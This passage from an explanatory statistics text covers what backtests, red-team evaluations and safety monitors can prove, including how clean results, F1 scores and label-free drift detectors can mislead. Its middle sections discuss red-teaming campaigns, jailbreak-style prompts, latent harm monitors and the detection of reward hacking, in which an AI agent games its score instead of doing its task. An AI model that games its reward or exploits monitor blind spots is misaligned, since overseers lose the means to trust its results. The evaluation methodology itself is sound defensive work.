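The table gives false-green rates but no false omission rate, because that would require knowing how many banks have inaccurate models. If half of all models had 98 percent coverage and the rest were accurate, 33 percent of green results would be false. If a fifth of models had 98 percent coverage, 11 percent of green results would be false.

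All these probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent. If exceptions came a week at a time, on all five trading days or on none, the test would fail about 39 percent of accurate models instead of 10.8 percent, and it would pass about 22 percent of models with 97 percent coverage instead of 12.8 percent.

In practice, exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) cluster in time. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily VaR of five large US banks with their trading results from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates statistically consistent with 1 percent. But almost all the exceptions came after the crisis began in mid-2007, when losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 10 percent of days, depending on the bank. Most of the banks had almost none before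 that, partly because the reported trading results included fees and commissions, which are normally positive, while VaR covered only the positions.

The 1996 framework allowed for the possibility that one sudden change in markets could cause many exceptions. This happened in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, found that nine of the most important US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter, enough for the amber zone. To check whether flaws in the banks' models explained this, they ran six standard models on a simple mix of stocks, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Even the best model had 6 exceptions. US regulators decided to disregard the exceptions from March 6 to March 27, which spared banks a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements.

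The comparison is decent evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the available alternatives. But losses on the positions the banks held still exceeded the VaR estimates, although the banks more than made up for those losses by trading during the day. The exceptions were therefore mostly false alarms if the test is meant to judge the quality of the modeling, but not if it is meant to check whether VaR covered the losses on those positions.

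### What zero failures proves

A record with no failures at all is easy to mistake for proof that there is no risk. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system has no failures in 20 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9 percent. A system that fails about one time in seven would pass all 20 trials about 5 percent of the time.

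For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can conclude that its rate is probably below 3 percent, but 3 percent is still high for a fatal complication.

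An upper bound can overstate a risk when people treat it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes this problem for side effects that never appear in a drug's trials and come to light only after it is on sale. Regulatory guidance tells companies to classify the frequency of these side effects by the rule of three, which can make them look more common than they are.

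The *n* in these formulas is the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of runs. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for finding faults in a decision-making system over 3,456,000 simulated episodes. Episodes that involve the same component are not independent evidence, so they counted only the 20 distinct components they could assess when measuring how often the method reports a fault in a healthy component. The method reported no faults in the 20, which gave an upper bound of 13.9 percent, below the 20 percent limit set in advance. Counting each component separately under each level of demand would have given 0 out of 54 and an upper bound of only 5.4 percent.

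### Clean results from red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model's rate of harmful answers is an unacceptable *p*ᵤ, and that it is an acceptable *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

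Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. When the two candidate rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the model was unsafe should then be about 44 percent confident. When the candidate rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person's confidence should fall to about 7 percent.

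Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ. With *r* = *p*ₛ/*p*ᵤ,

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)].

The required number grows in inverse proportion to the rate of harm. For *r* = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
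|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right τ depends on the stakes. For a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, τ is 0.01 and the last row applies. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

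Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more data than bounding one model's failure rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23 percent.

Kaur claims that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If an unsafe model answers harmfully 1 percent of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is correct, but both results are then evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful answers. With 520 prompts, the two results point in opposite directions only when the unsafe model's rate is below about 0.27 percent, and within that range the clean result is stronger only above about 0.13 percent. One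 reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output, while a clean record of any length is very weak evidence that it can't.

The same formula covers skilled testers who adapt their attacks, if *p*ᵤ and *p*ₛ now stand for the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If those chances are 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, at an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent, to lower the odds as much. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, because the campaign usually succeeds against safe models too. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations. Measuring the real chance of success against an unsafe model requires trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe, and the developers who build such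 models almost never report how often the attack works. The chance of success against a safe model is even harder to estimate.

These calculations assume independent trials. Benchmarks often include many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. An adaptive campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it involves, since each attempt builds on the last.

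A safety claim can change depending on whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reports harmful responses to 4 out of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

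Distribution shift is the most serious limit on what a clean result shows. A clean result bounds the rate of harm on prompts like those in the test. It puts no bound on harm in deployment without an assumption that links the test to real use, because all the harm could come from kinds of requests that the test hardly includes. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, the real queries were mostly ordinary, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type.

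### How a correct rate can mislead

R-Judge is a benchmark that tests whether a language model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of four benchmarks for agents, calculated what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. If π is the share of unsafe records, such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

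F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97 percent of the harmless records, the most of any model, but scored 0.702, barely more than labeling every record unsafe.

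F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing a harmless record. The constant answer has a false-green rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100 percent, and F1 mostly rewards the first. F1 also depends on the mix of cases. The constant answer would score 0.95 if 90 percent of the records were unsafe, and 0.18 if 10 percent were. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model gets right. The constant answer scores 0.5 on this measure and o3-mini scores 0.76. Balanced accuracy is a clear improvement on F1, but it still doesn't show that o3-mini missed about 45 percent of the unsafe records.

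Detection rates mislead in a similar way when detectors have different false alarm rates. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, used language models to look for reward hacking, in which an AI agent games its score instead of doing the task. The test included 14 episodes with attempted hacks and 35 in which the agent had simply failed. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the failures. With another, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 failures, so the second prompt had mostly made the model more likely to flag any episode.

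One remedy is to measure how well a detector ranks cases, whatever its threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two prompts had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.70, a much smaller difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, reached 0.80 and caught 9 of the 14 hacks with one false alarm. Because there were so few hacks, the 95 percent interval for its AUC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The good cases here were honest failures in which the score exceeded the agent's real progress, as it does in a successful hack. These are much harder to tell from hacks than honest successes are, so AUCs from tests with easier good cases aren't comparable.

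Another remedy is to compare detectors at the same false alarm rate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. Their baseline was the model's own refusals, since a refusal in effect flags the request. On prompts reworded to disguise their nature, a typical model refused 32 percent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. One monitor caught 44 percent of the harmful prompts when it read the activity just before the reply, and 23 percent when it read the activity at the end of the request. Both versions had been nearly perfect on prompts without this rewording.

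The gain from 32 to 44 percent is less impressive than it looks, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. The search had classed 135 audited replies to harmful prompts as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used different wording. Labeling errors therefore probably inflated the baseline's false-green rate.

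A matched false alarm rate also holds only for the harmless cases used to match it. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using harmless requests that sound alarming, one monitor beat the model's refusals by a wide margin. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59 percent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model refused 4 percent of those harmless requests.

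What counts as a false alarm can also be unclear. Zhu and Chang ran a detector on 45 batches of data from their simulated system, none with a planted fault, and it raised an alarm on 29. The batches came from three levels of demand, and the detector was meant to flag conditions that no longer matched the middle level, so the 64 percent alarm rate is not necessarily a false alarm rate.

| Demand | Alarms |
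|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 15 |
| Middle, the detector's reference | 0 of 15 |
| High | 14 of 15 |

There were no false alarms in the 15 batches at the middle level, the only level where an alarm would have been a mistake. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is still 18 percent, and higher if the batches aren't independent. The other 29 alarms correctly detected a shift, but an operator who took them as reports of a fault would have been wrong every time. Anyone who quotes a false alarm rate therefore needs to say what the alarm is supposed to mean.

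Zhu and Chang also did not score cases with too little data. Of 72 combinations of component and demand level, they excluded 17 at the start and one more later. Counting these 18 as "no fault found" would have marked a quarter of the combinations green without any evidence. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* instead counts a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate its VaR or its trading result.

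A detection rate also depends on the size of the problem, so a developer could truthfully report 0 or 100 percent for the same method, depending on the size tested. When the planted faults affected about 15 percent of a component's normal activity, Zhu and Chang's method detected none in the 54 combinations they could score. At 50 percent it detected 35 or 37, depending on how they chose the faults, and at 95 percent it detected all 54.

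### Time to detection

None of these rates reflect when the alarm comes. A checker that catches every mismatch a year late has a perfect detection rate, even though people relied on false greens for a year. *Time to detection* is the delay between the start of a mismatch and the first alarm. In the plant example, 12 percent of all periods after the shift are false greens, so every 25 periods of delay add about three more.

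The delay, like the detection rate, means little without the false alarm rate, since a checker that always raises an alarm has no delay. Suppose a checker runs every period, its results are independent, and it raises an alarm in 75 percent of periods during a lasting mismatch and in 5 percent otherwise. It will take 1.3 periods on average to detect the mismatch, and will give a false alarm about every 20 periods when there is no mismatch. If the plant waits for two alarms in a row before it acts, the average delay rises to 3.1 periods, but the average wait for a false alarm rises to 420. That would be a good trade for most plants, though not if the harm is sudden and irreversible.

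The Basel test is slow by this standard. If an accurate model's coverage falls to 98 percent, five exceptions take 250 trading days on average, or 100 days if coverage falls to 95 percent. Supervisors formally count exceptions each quarter, which can add up to three months. This kind of test also has to wait for outcomes, which takes a day for a bank but can take years for a cancer trial.

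## Can a mismatch be detected before the outcomes are known?

A checker that uses only a model's inputs, predictions and scores would avoid the wait for outcomes. Machine learning researchers call such a checker *label-free*, because they call the recorded outcome of a case its "label". Label-free checkers can detect many kinds of change, but there is one kind that none of them can detect.

### Two worlds with the same data

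Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example judges patients' risk by fever alone. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have a fever and get a high risk score. When the hospital validated the score, 30 percent of patients with a fever had pneumonia, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

A year later, 200 in every 1,000 patients still have a fever. In one scenario, nothing else has changed. In another, a new strain causes pneumonia without fever, and 20 percent of the patients without a fever now have pneumonia, although they look the same on arrival as such patients did before.

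| | Patients | Cases if nothing changed | Cases with the new strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever, low score | 800 | 16 | 160 |
| Fever, high score | 200 | 60 | 60 |

The inputs and scores are the same in both worlds, so a label-free checker will raise an alarm equally often in both. Its mismatch detection rate in the second world therefore equals its false alarm rate in the first. If the hospital accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of months, the checker will raise an alarm in 5 percent of the months with the new strain, which is no better than chance. More patients or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because this shift, unlike the one described earlier, leaves the inputs unchanged as well as the metric.

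A checker can avoid missing anything by always raising an alarm, so the question is how much less useful a checker must be when the outcomes are unknown. Two theorems from 2026 give partial answers. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a list of plausible answers, such as several possible diagnoses. The list has to include the right answer in, say, 90 percent of the cases of each disease. They prove that labeled data from the old conditions and unlimited unlabeled data from the new ones don't, in general, determine how long the lists need to be. In the hospital example, a tool that has to work whether or not the new strain exists must list pneumonia for about 690 of the 800 patients without a fever. If the strain doesn't exist, 420 would be enough.

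The other theorem concerns detectors that flag individual inputs as abnormal. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) derives a ceiling on the share of harmful inputs that a label-free detector can be sure of catching. If the detector may flag at most a share α of legitimate inputs, and a share π of all inputs is harmful, the ceiling is

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)).

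A simple count gives the same result. Let α be 10 percent and π 5 percent. In the first case, 50 of 1,000 inputs are harmful and look exactly like the most unusual 10 percent of the 950 legitimate ones, so 145 inputs look alike. In the second case, all 1,000 inputs are legitimate and the 145 unusual ones come from harmless drift, so the detector may flag at most 100. Because the detector can't tell the two cases apart, it catches on average at most 100 in 145 of the harmful inputs, or 69 percent.

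With a false alarm limit of 1 percent, the ceiling falls to 17 percent. If the harmful inputs look like ordinary legitimate ones, the same count gives a ceiling of α, as in the hospital. These are worst cases, and a detector can do better when harmful inputs look different from anything legitimate. Balachandran's label-free method, tested on images, text and documents, caught a median of 67 percent of what an ideal threshold would have caught. Limited data caused part of the shortfall.

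### Assumptions that make detection possible

The impossibility results apply when nothing limits how the new conditions can differ from the old ones. Han and colleagues point out that the results don't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, under label shift, or with a limit on how much the probabilities can change. Each of these assumptions links the unseen outcomes to something the hospital already knows.

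Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients now have a fever instead of 200.

- Under covariate shift, the old risks still apply, so the hospital should expect 2 percent of 700 patients and 30 percent of 300, which is 104 cases.
- Under label shift, 60 in 76 people with pneumonia still have a fever, and so do 140 in 924 people without it. Pneumonia itself must then have become more common, and the hospital should expect about 233 cases.
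- With a limit on change, the hospital gets a range. If no combination of symptoms and outcome has become more than twice as common, there are at most 152 cases.

The calculation under label shift is useful for any imperfect test. Let *q* be the share of all people who test positive, *s* the share of sick people who do, and *f* the share of healthy people who do. Then *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the true rate of sickness, and so

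*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests.

The same 300 fevers imply 104 cases under one assumption and 233 under another, and the count of fevers can't show which is right. To choose between them, the hospital would have to know why more patients have a fever. A new retirement home nearby would suggest covariate shift, while a hard winter would suggest label shift. In practice, people often pick an assumption because their method requires it.

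### What label-free checkers measure

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) separate two questions that people often confuse: whether the data have changed since the model's release, and whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount. Testing for a change in the inputs doesn't require outcomes, but testing performance directly does. Many medical tools apparently get neither test. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

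The most common checks that don't need outcome labels test for a change in the inputs or scores. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bands and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bands. By convention, a PSI above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, but this threshold has little theoretical basis. With two bands, if the share of high-risk scores doubles from 20 to 40 percent, the PSI is 0.196, just under the threshold.

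Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, so average confidence is an estimate of accuracy. A variant starts from the error rate in validation. If the model got 8 percent of validation cases wrong, its developers find the confidence level that 8 percent of those cases fell below. If 20 percent of new cases fall below that level, they estimate a 20 percent error rate on the new cases.

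Both estimates fail if the link between confidence and errors changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy under distribution shift, because models often remain confident when they are wrong. For a safety metric, overestimating accuracy is worse than underestimating it. The paper's alternative method compares a detector's output with the mix of classes in its training data. This method did better on measured radar data, but a real change in how often targets appear would look like a loss of accuracy.

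Another approach is to compare the answers of several models. Models trained separately tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data are consistent with more than one answer. Disagreement can therefore be a sign of errors, but it doesn't reveal errors that the models share, which are likely when they have the same design and learned from the same data.

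### How D3M works

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) is a three-step disagreement method meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present it in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

1. Training. Developers give the model a last layer that produces a probability distribution over its scores for each case. The average of this distribution supplies the model's normal prediction, and random draws from it supply alternative predictions.
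2. Calibration. They take a batch of familiar cases that the model wasn't trained on and draw many alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the normal predictions, and they record the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how high the figure gets when nothing has changed.
3. Deployment. They calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases. If it is at least as high as the top 10 percent of the recorded figures, D3M raises an alarm.

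The false alarm rate is then about 10 percent when there is no shift. The paper also proves that D3M detects harmful shifts and doesn't flag harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. The method couldn't detect the new pneumonia strain, because patients who look the same produce the same disagreement.

The table shows how often D3M, Detectron and the score test detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that, unlike D3M, needs the original training data while the model is in use. The score test checks for a change in the model's output scores.

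| Shift | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photos | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

All three had a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, so the score test did about as well on the photos as random alarms would have. D3M did much better, but its results varied a lot between training runs. On the heart patients, with 50 cases per batch, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trains its model once can't know whether it got a good run.

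The paper also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy on data from later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the shift. These results are encouraging, but the first is the paper's only test of false alarms on a harmless real-world shift.

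### Alarms on harmless shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested for such false alarms more broadly, comparing 15 existing detectors with a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets. The models were prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. In seven datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which the paper counts as harmful. In the other seven, accuracy fell by less or rose.

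CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on some familiar cases with known outcomes. These two aims conflict much less when the batch is unfamiliar than when it is familiar, so CALD raises an alarm when the model can do both unusually well.

These are simple averages over the datasets, for batches of 128 cases. TabICL and TabPFN are the two PFNs in the study.

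| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new inputs (D-MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Distance to the nearest familiar cases | 86% | 86% |
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

The threshold allowed alarms on 5 percent of batches when there was no shift, but that rate is almost irrelevant to how often the detectors responded to harmless shifts. The second detector in the table responded to harmful and harmless shifts equally often, so its alarms did not help distinguish between them. In one dataset on personal incomes, accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch.

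CALD with TabICL has the best combination in this table, though its lead over plain confidence is smaller than the paper's discussion suggests. Its developers chose one of its settings separately for each dataset, using data from the shift it was supposed to detect, which nobody could do in real use. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting. However, some of the "harmless" shifts reduced accuracy by 4.4 or 4.5 points, and a hospital might want to know about those.

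Even a 43 percent alarm rate on harmless shifts is a problem if most shifts are harmless. If nine in ten shifts are harmless, only about one in five of the alarms that shifts trigger will be for a harmful shift. People who get four useless alarms for each useful one will probably start to ignore all of them.

Shift detectors respond to any change in the distribution of inputs, but a model's accuracy changes only when the share of cases it gets wrong changes. If a model is 95 percent accurate for both young and old patients, a shift from mostly young to mostly old patients will trigger a detector but leave accuracy at 95 percent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no detector of this kind can match its alarms perfectly to harm.

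Some detectors try to adapt to harmless drift by learning from the unlabeled stream, because a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. In Balachandran's experiments, detectors set to flag 10 percent of legitimate inputs flagged 19.4 percent, because the new legitimate inputs differed slightly from the old ones. But adaptation can also increase false alarms, because a detector that stores flagged inputs as examples of abnormal ones will store some normal inputs by mistake and then flag more like them. When abnormal inputs were rare and came in bursts, over 90 percent of the stored "abnormal" examples were normal. Balachandran's remedy is to judge each candidate against a fixed reference set, so that earlier mistakes can't influence later judgments.

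### Changes that leave the scores untouched

Label-free checkers also make the opposite error of missing real shifts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) used about 590,000 online payments to simulate a fraud model whose labels arrive 30 to 180 days late. A combination of score, input and confidence checks detected every artificial shift that affected the inputs, but none that changed only which payments were fraudulent. Those misses were certain in advance, since the shifts changed nothing the checks measured, but the danger is real because fraudsters have a strong incentive to make their payments look legitimate.

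Solozobov sorts the available monitoring methods into seven categories. The ratings for concept shift are Solozobov's own judgments, and the experiment covered only the first three.

| What people monitor | Rating for concept shift | Main blind spot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | None | Fraud that gets ordinary scores | Minutes to hours |
| Distribution of inputs | None | Any change in outcomes alone | Almost none |
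| The model's uncertainty | Weak | Confident errors | Almost none |
| Disagreement among models | Moderate | Errors the models share | Almost none, but weeks or months to retrain the other models |
| Complaints, manual reviews and staff overrides | Moderate | Changes in policy, season or staffing | Days to weeks |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Moderate | Changes in how fast people report fraud | Days to weeks |
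| Substitute labels, such as card network alerts | Moderate | Errors in the substitutes, and fraudsters who target them | Almost none |

No category gets a strong rating for concept shift. The last three rate higher than the first three largely because they use some information about outcomes. For example, a customer who complains about a strange charge supplies an unreliable label. The rating for disagreement seems too high. If all the models were trained on old outcomes, a pure concept shift won't change how much they disagree, so at least one must be trained on newer outcomes for disagreement to reveal the shift.

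A detector can also miss a change that is visible in the inputs if it learned to ignore the relevant features during training. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2025), and prove that a detector trained without labels will fail when the features its training task requires are independent of the labels people care about. In one example, the internal features of a detector meant to flag unfamiliar facial expressions hardly responded to eyebrows and mouths. The usual benchmarks miss this weakness because their unfamiliar images come from a different dataset, where almost everything looks different. A harder test withholds some classes of the same dataset from training, such as a few of the expressions. Labels from the old conditions can help here, but they wouldn't have helped the hospital with its new strain.

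### What a small audit buys

People can often learn some outcomes early by paying to have them checked. A company can't have experts read every answer its chatbot gives, but it can have them read a few hundred. If it chooses those at random from current answers, it can estimate the quality of current answers overall without assuming anything about the shift.

Let *M* be the metric's value for an item and *Y* the true outcome. For every item, *Y* = *M* + (*Y* − *M*). The same holds for averages, so

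mean outcome = mean metric + mean error.

The company knows the mean metric for all items and can estimate the mean error from the random audit. Combining the two is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023.

Suppose an automatic grader flags 2 percent of 10,000 answers as harmful. People then audit 400 of the 10,000, chosen at random, and find 20 harmful answers. The grader flagged 8 of the 400, missing 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagging 2 harmless ones. It therefore underestimated the harmful rate in the sample by (14 − 2) / 400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 2 + 3 = 5 percent.

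The errors are +1 for 14 answers, −1 for 2 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 16/400 − 0.03² = 0.0391. The standard error of the correction is √(0.0391/400), or about 1 percentage point. The true rate is therefore probably between 3 and 7 percent, and the grader's 2 percent is too low. The audit's estimate of the false-green rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, but with so few harmful answers the true figure could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent.

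Most of the estimate's precision comes from the audit. Without the grader, 20 harmful answers out of 400 would also give an estimate of 5 percent, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Adding the grader improves precision about as much as auditing 86 more answers would. If the grader had missed only 2 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2 harmless ones, the standard error would be 0.5 points, and the company would need to audit about 1,900 answers to match that without a grader.

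Audits need many labels when the outcome is rare or when people want a guarantee for each kind of case. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an audit of 400 will almost certainly find none. Han and colleagues' method guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that a classifier's list of possible answers includes the right one 90 percent of the time in every class. With 10 classes, it needs at least 57 labeled cases of each before it can leave anything off the list. With 60 classes, it needs 74 of each. The number per class rises slowly as classes are added, but if a class makes up 1 percent of cases, people will have to label about 5,700 random cases to find 57 of it. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

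### Old audits and biased audits

An audit describes the conditions at the time it was done. If the company skips next month's audit and reuses the old one, it can add the same 3 points again or apply the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old audit's rates, in which the grader flagged 30 percent of harmful answers and about 0.5 percent of harmless ones. In both rows below, the true rate of harmful answers has risen to 15 percent.

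| What changed | Grader flags | Old error added | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm tripled | 4.9% | 7.9% | 15% |
| A new kind of harm appeared that the grader always misses | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The first row is a label shift, which the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for. The second is a concept shift, and both estimates stay near the old 5 percent. A new random audit would give the correct estimate on average in both cases.

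Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a software package, *proxymate*, to diagnose problems with a proxy before anyone corrects it. It checks whether the labeled cases are typical, whether the proxy is right about individual cases, whether it gives the right total, and whether its relation to the outcome was stable across past settings, such as earlier experiments or time periods. Each correction the package offers depends on something staying the same.

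| Problem | Correction | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The labeled cases aren't typical | Give more weight to under-represented kinds of case | Similar cases have the same outcomes whether or not anyone reviewed them |
| The proxy's total is too high or too low | Add the mean audited error | The mean error among audited cases equals that among all current cases |
| The proxy is off by a regular amount across settings | Fit a line to past settings | The new setting follows the same line |
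| The proxy's bias varies between settings | Widen the margin of error | The new bias comes from the same distribution as past ones |

The diagnosis matters because a correction can do harm. Darmon and colleagues prove that adding the audited error to a proxy that is already accurate makes the estimate worse, because the audit adds noise. A correction based on the wrong sample can be far off. Meta wanted to know how common scam accounts were on a messaging platform. Experts had labeled about 42,000 accounts, but mostly from a queue of accounts that someone or something had already flagged. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidentiality and says that the relative sizes are preserved.)

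In the experts' sample, 31.9 percent of accounts were scams, but the estimate fell to 3.0 percent after the sample was reweighted to match the whole platform. The best-known remedy, adding the mean audited error, lowered one proxy's estimate only from 13.9 to 10.7 percent because it assumes the audited accounts are typical. In the reweighted sample, the three candidate proxies caught only 17 to 32 percent of scams, and the team rejected all three. Even the 3.0 percent is uncertain, since the package had issued a warning that the labeled accounts were too unusual for reweighting to fix fully. A few hundred accounts chosen at random might have been more useful than some of the 42,000.

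Another Meta team had more success predicting how experiments affect unpaid bills, which take over 60 days to show up. In 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, a model's immediate predictions were poor for individual customers but tracked the average effects well, and they got the direction of the effect right 23 times. The team now uses these predictions to decide whether an effect is good or bad, and waits for the real outcome when it needs to know the size.

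When no current outcomes are available, past data can still show how wrong a proxy tends to be. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) treat the proxy's bias in each setting as a random draw from a normal distribution. They estimate its mean and variance from past settings, after subtracting the variation due to small samples. They then correct the new reading for the mean bias and widen its margin of error to account for the variance. If the chatbot grader has read 3 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between months, a new reading of 2 percent becomes an estimate of 5 percent, with a range from about 1 to 9 percent.

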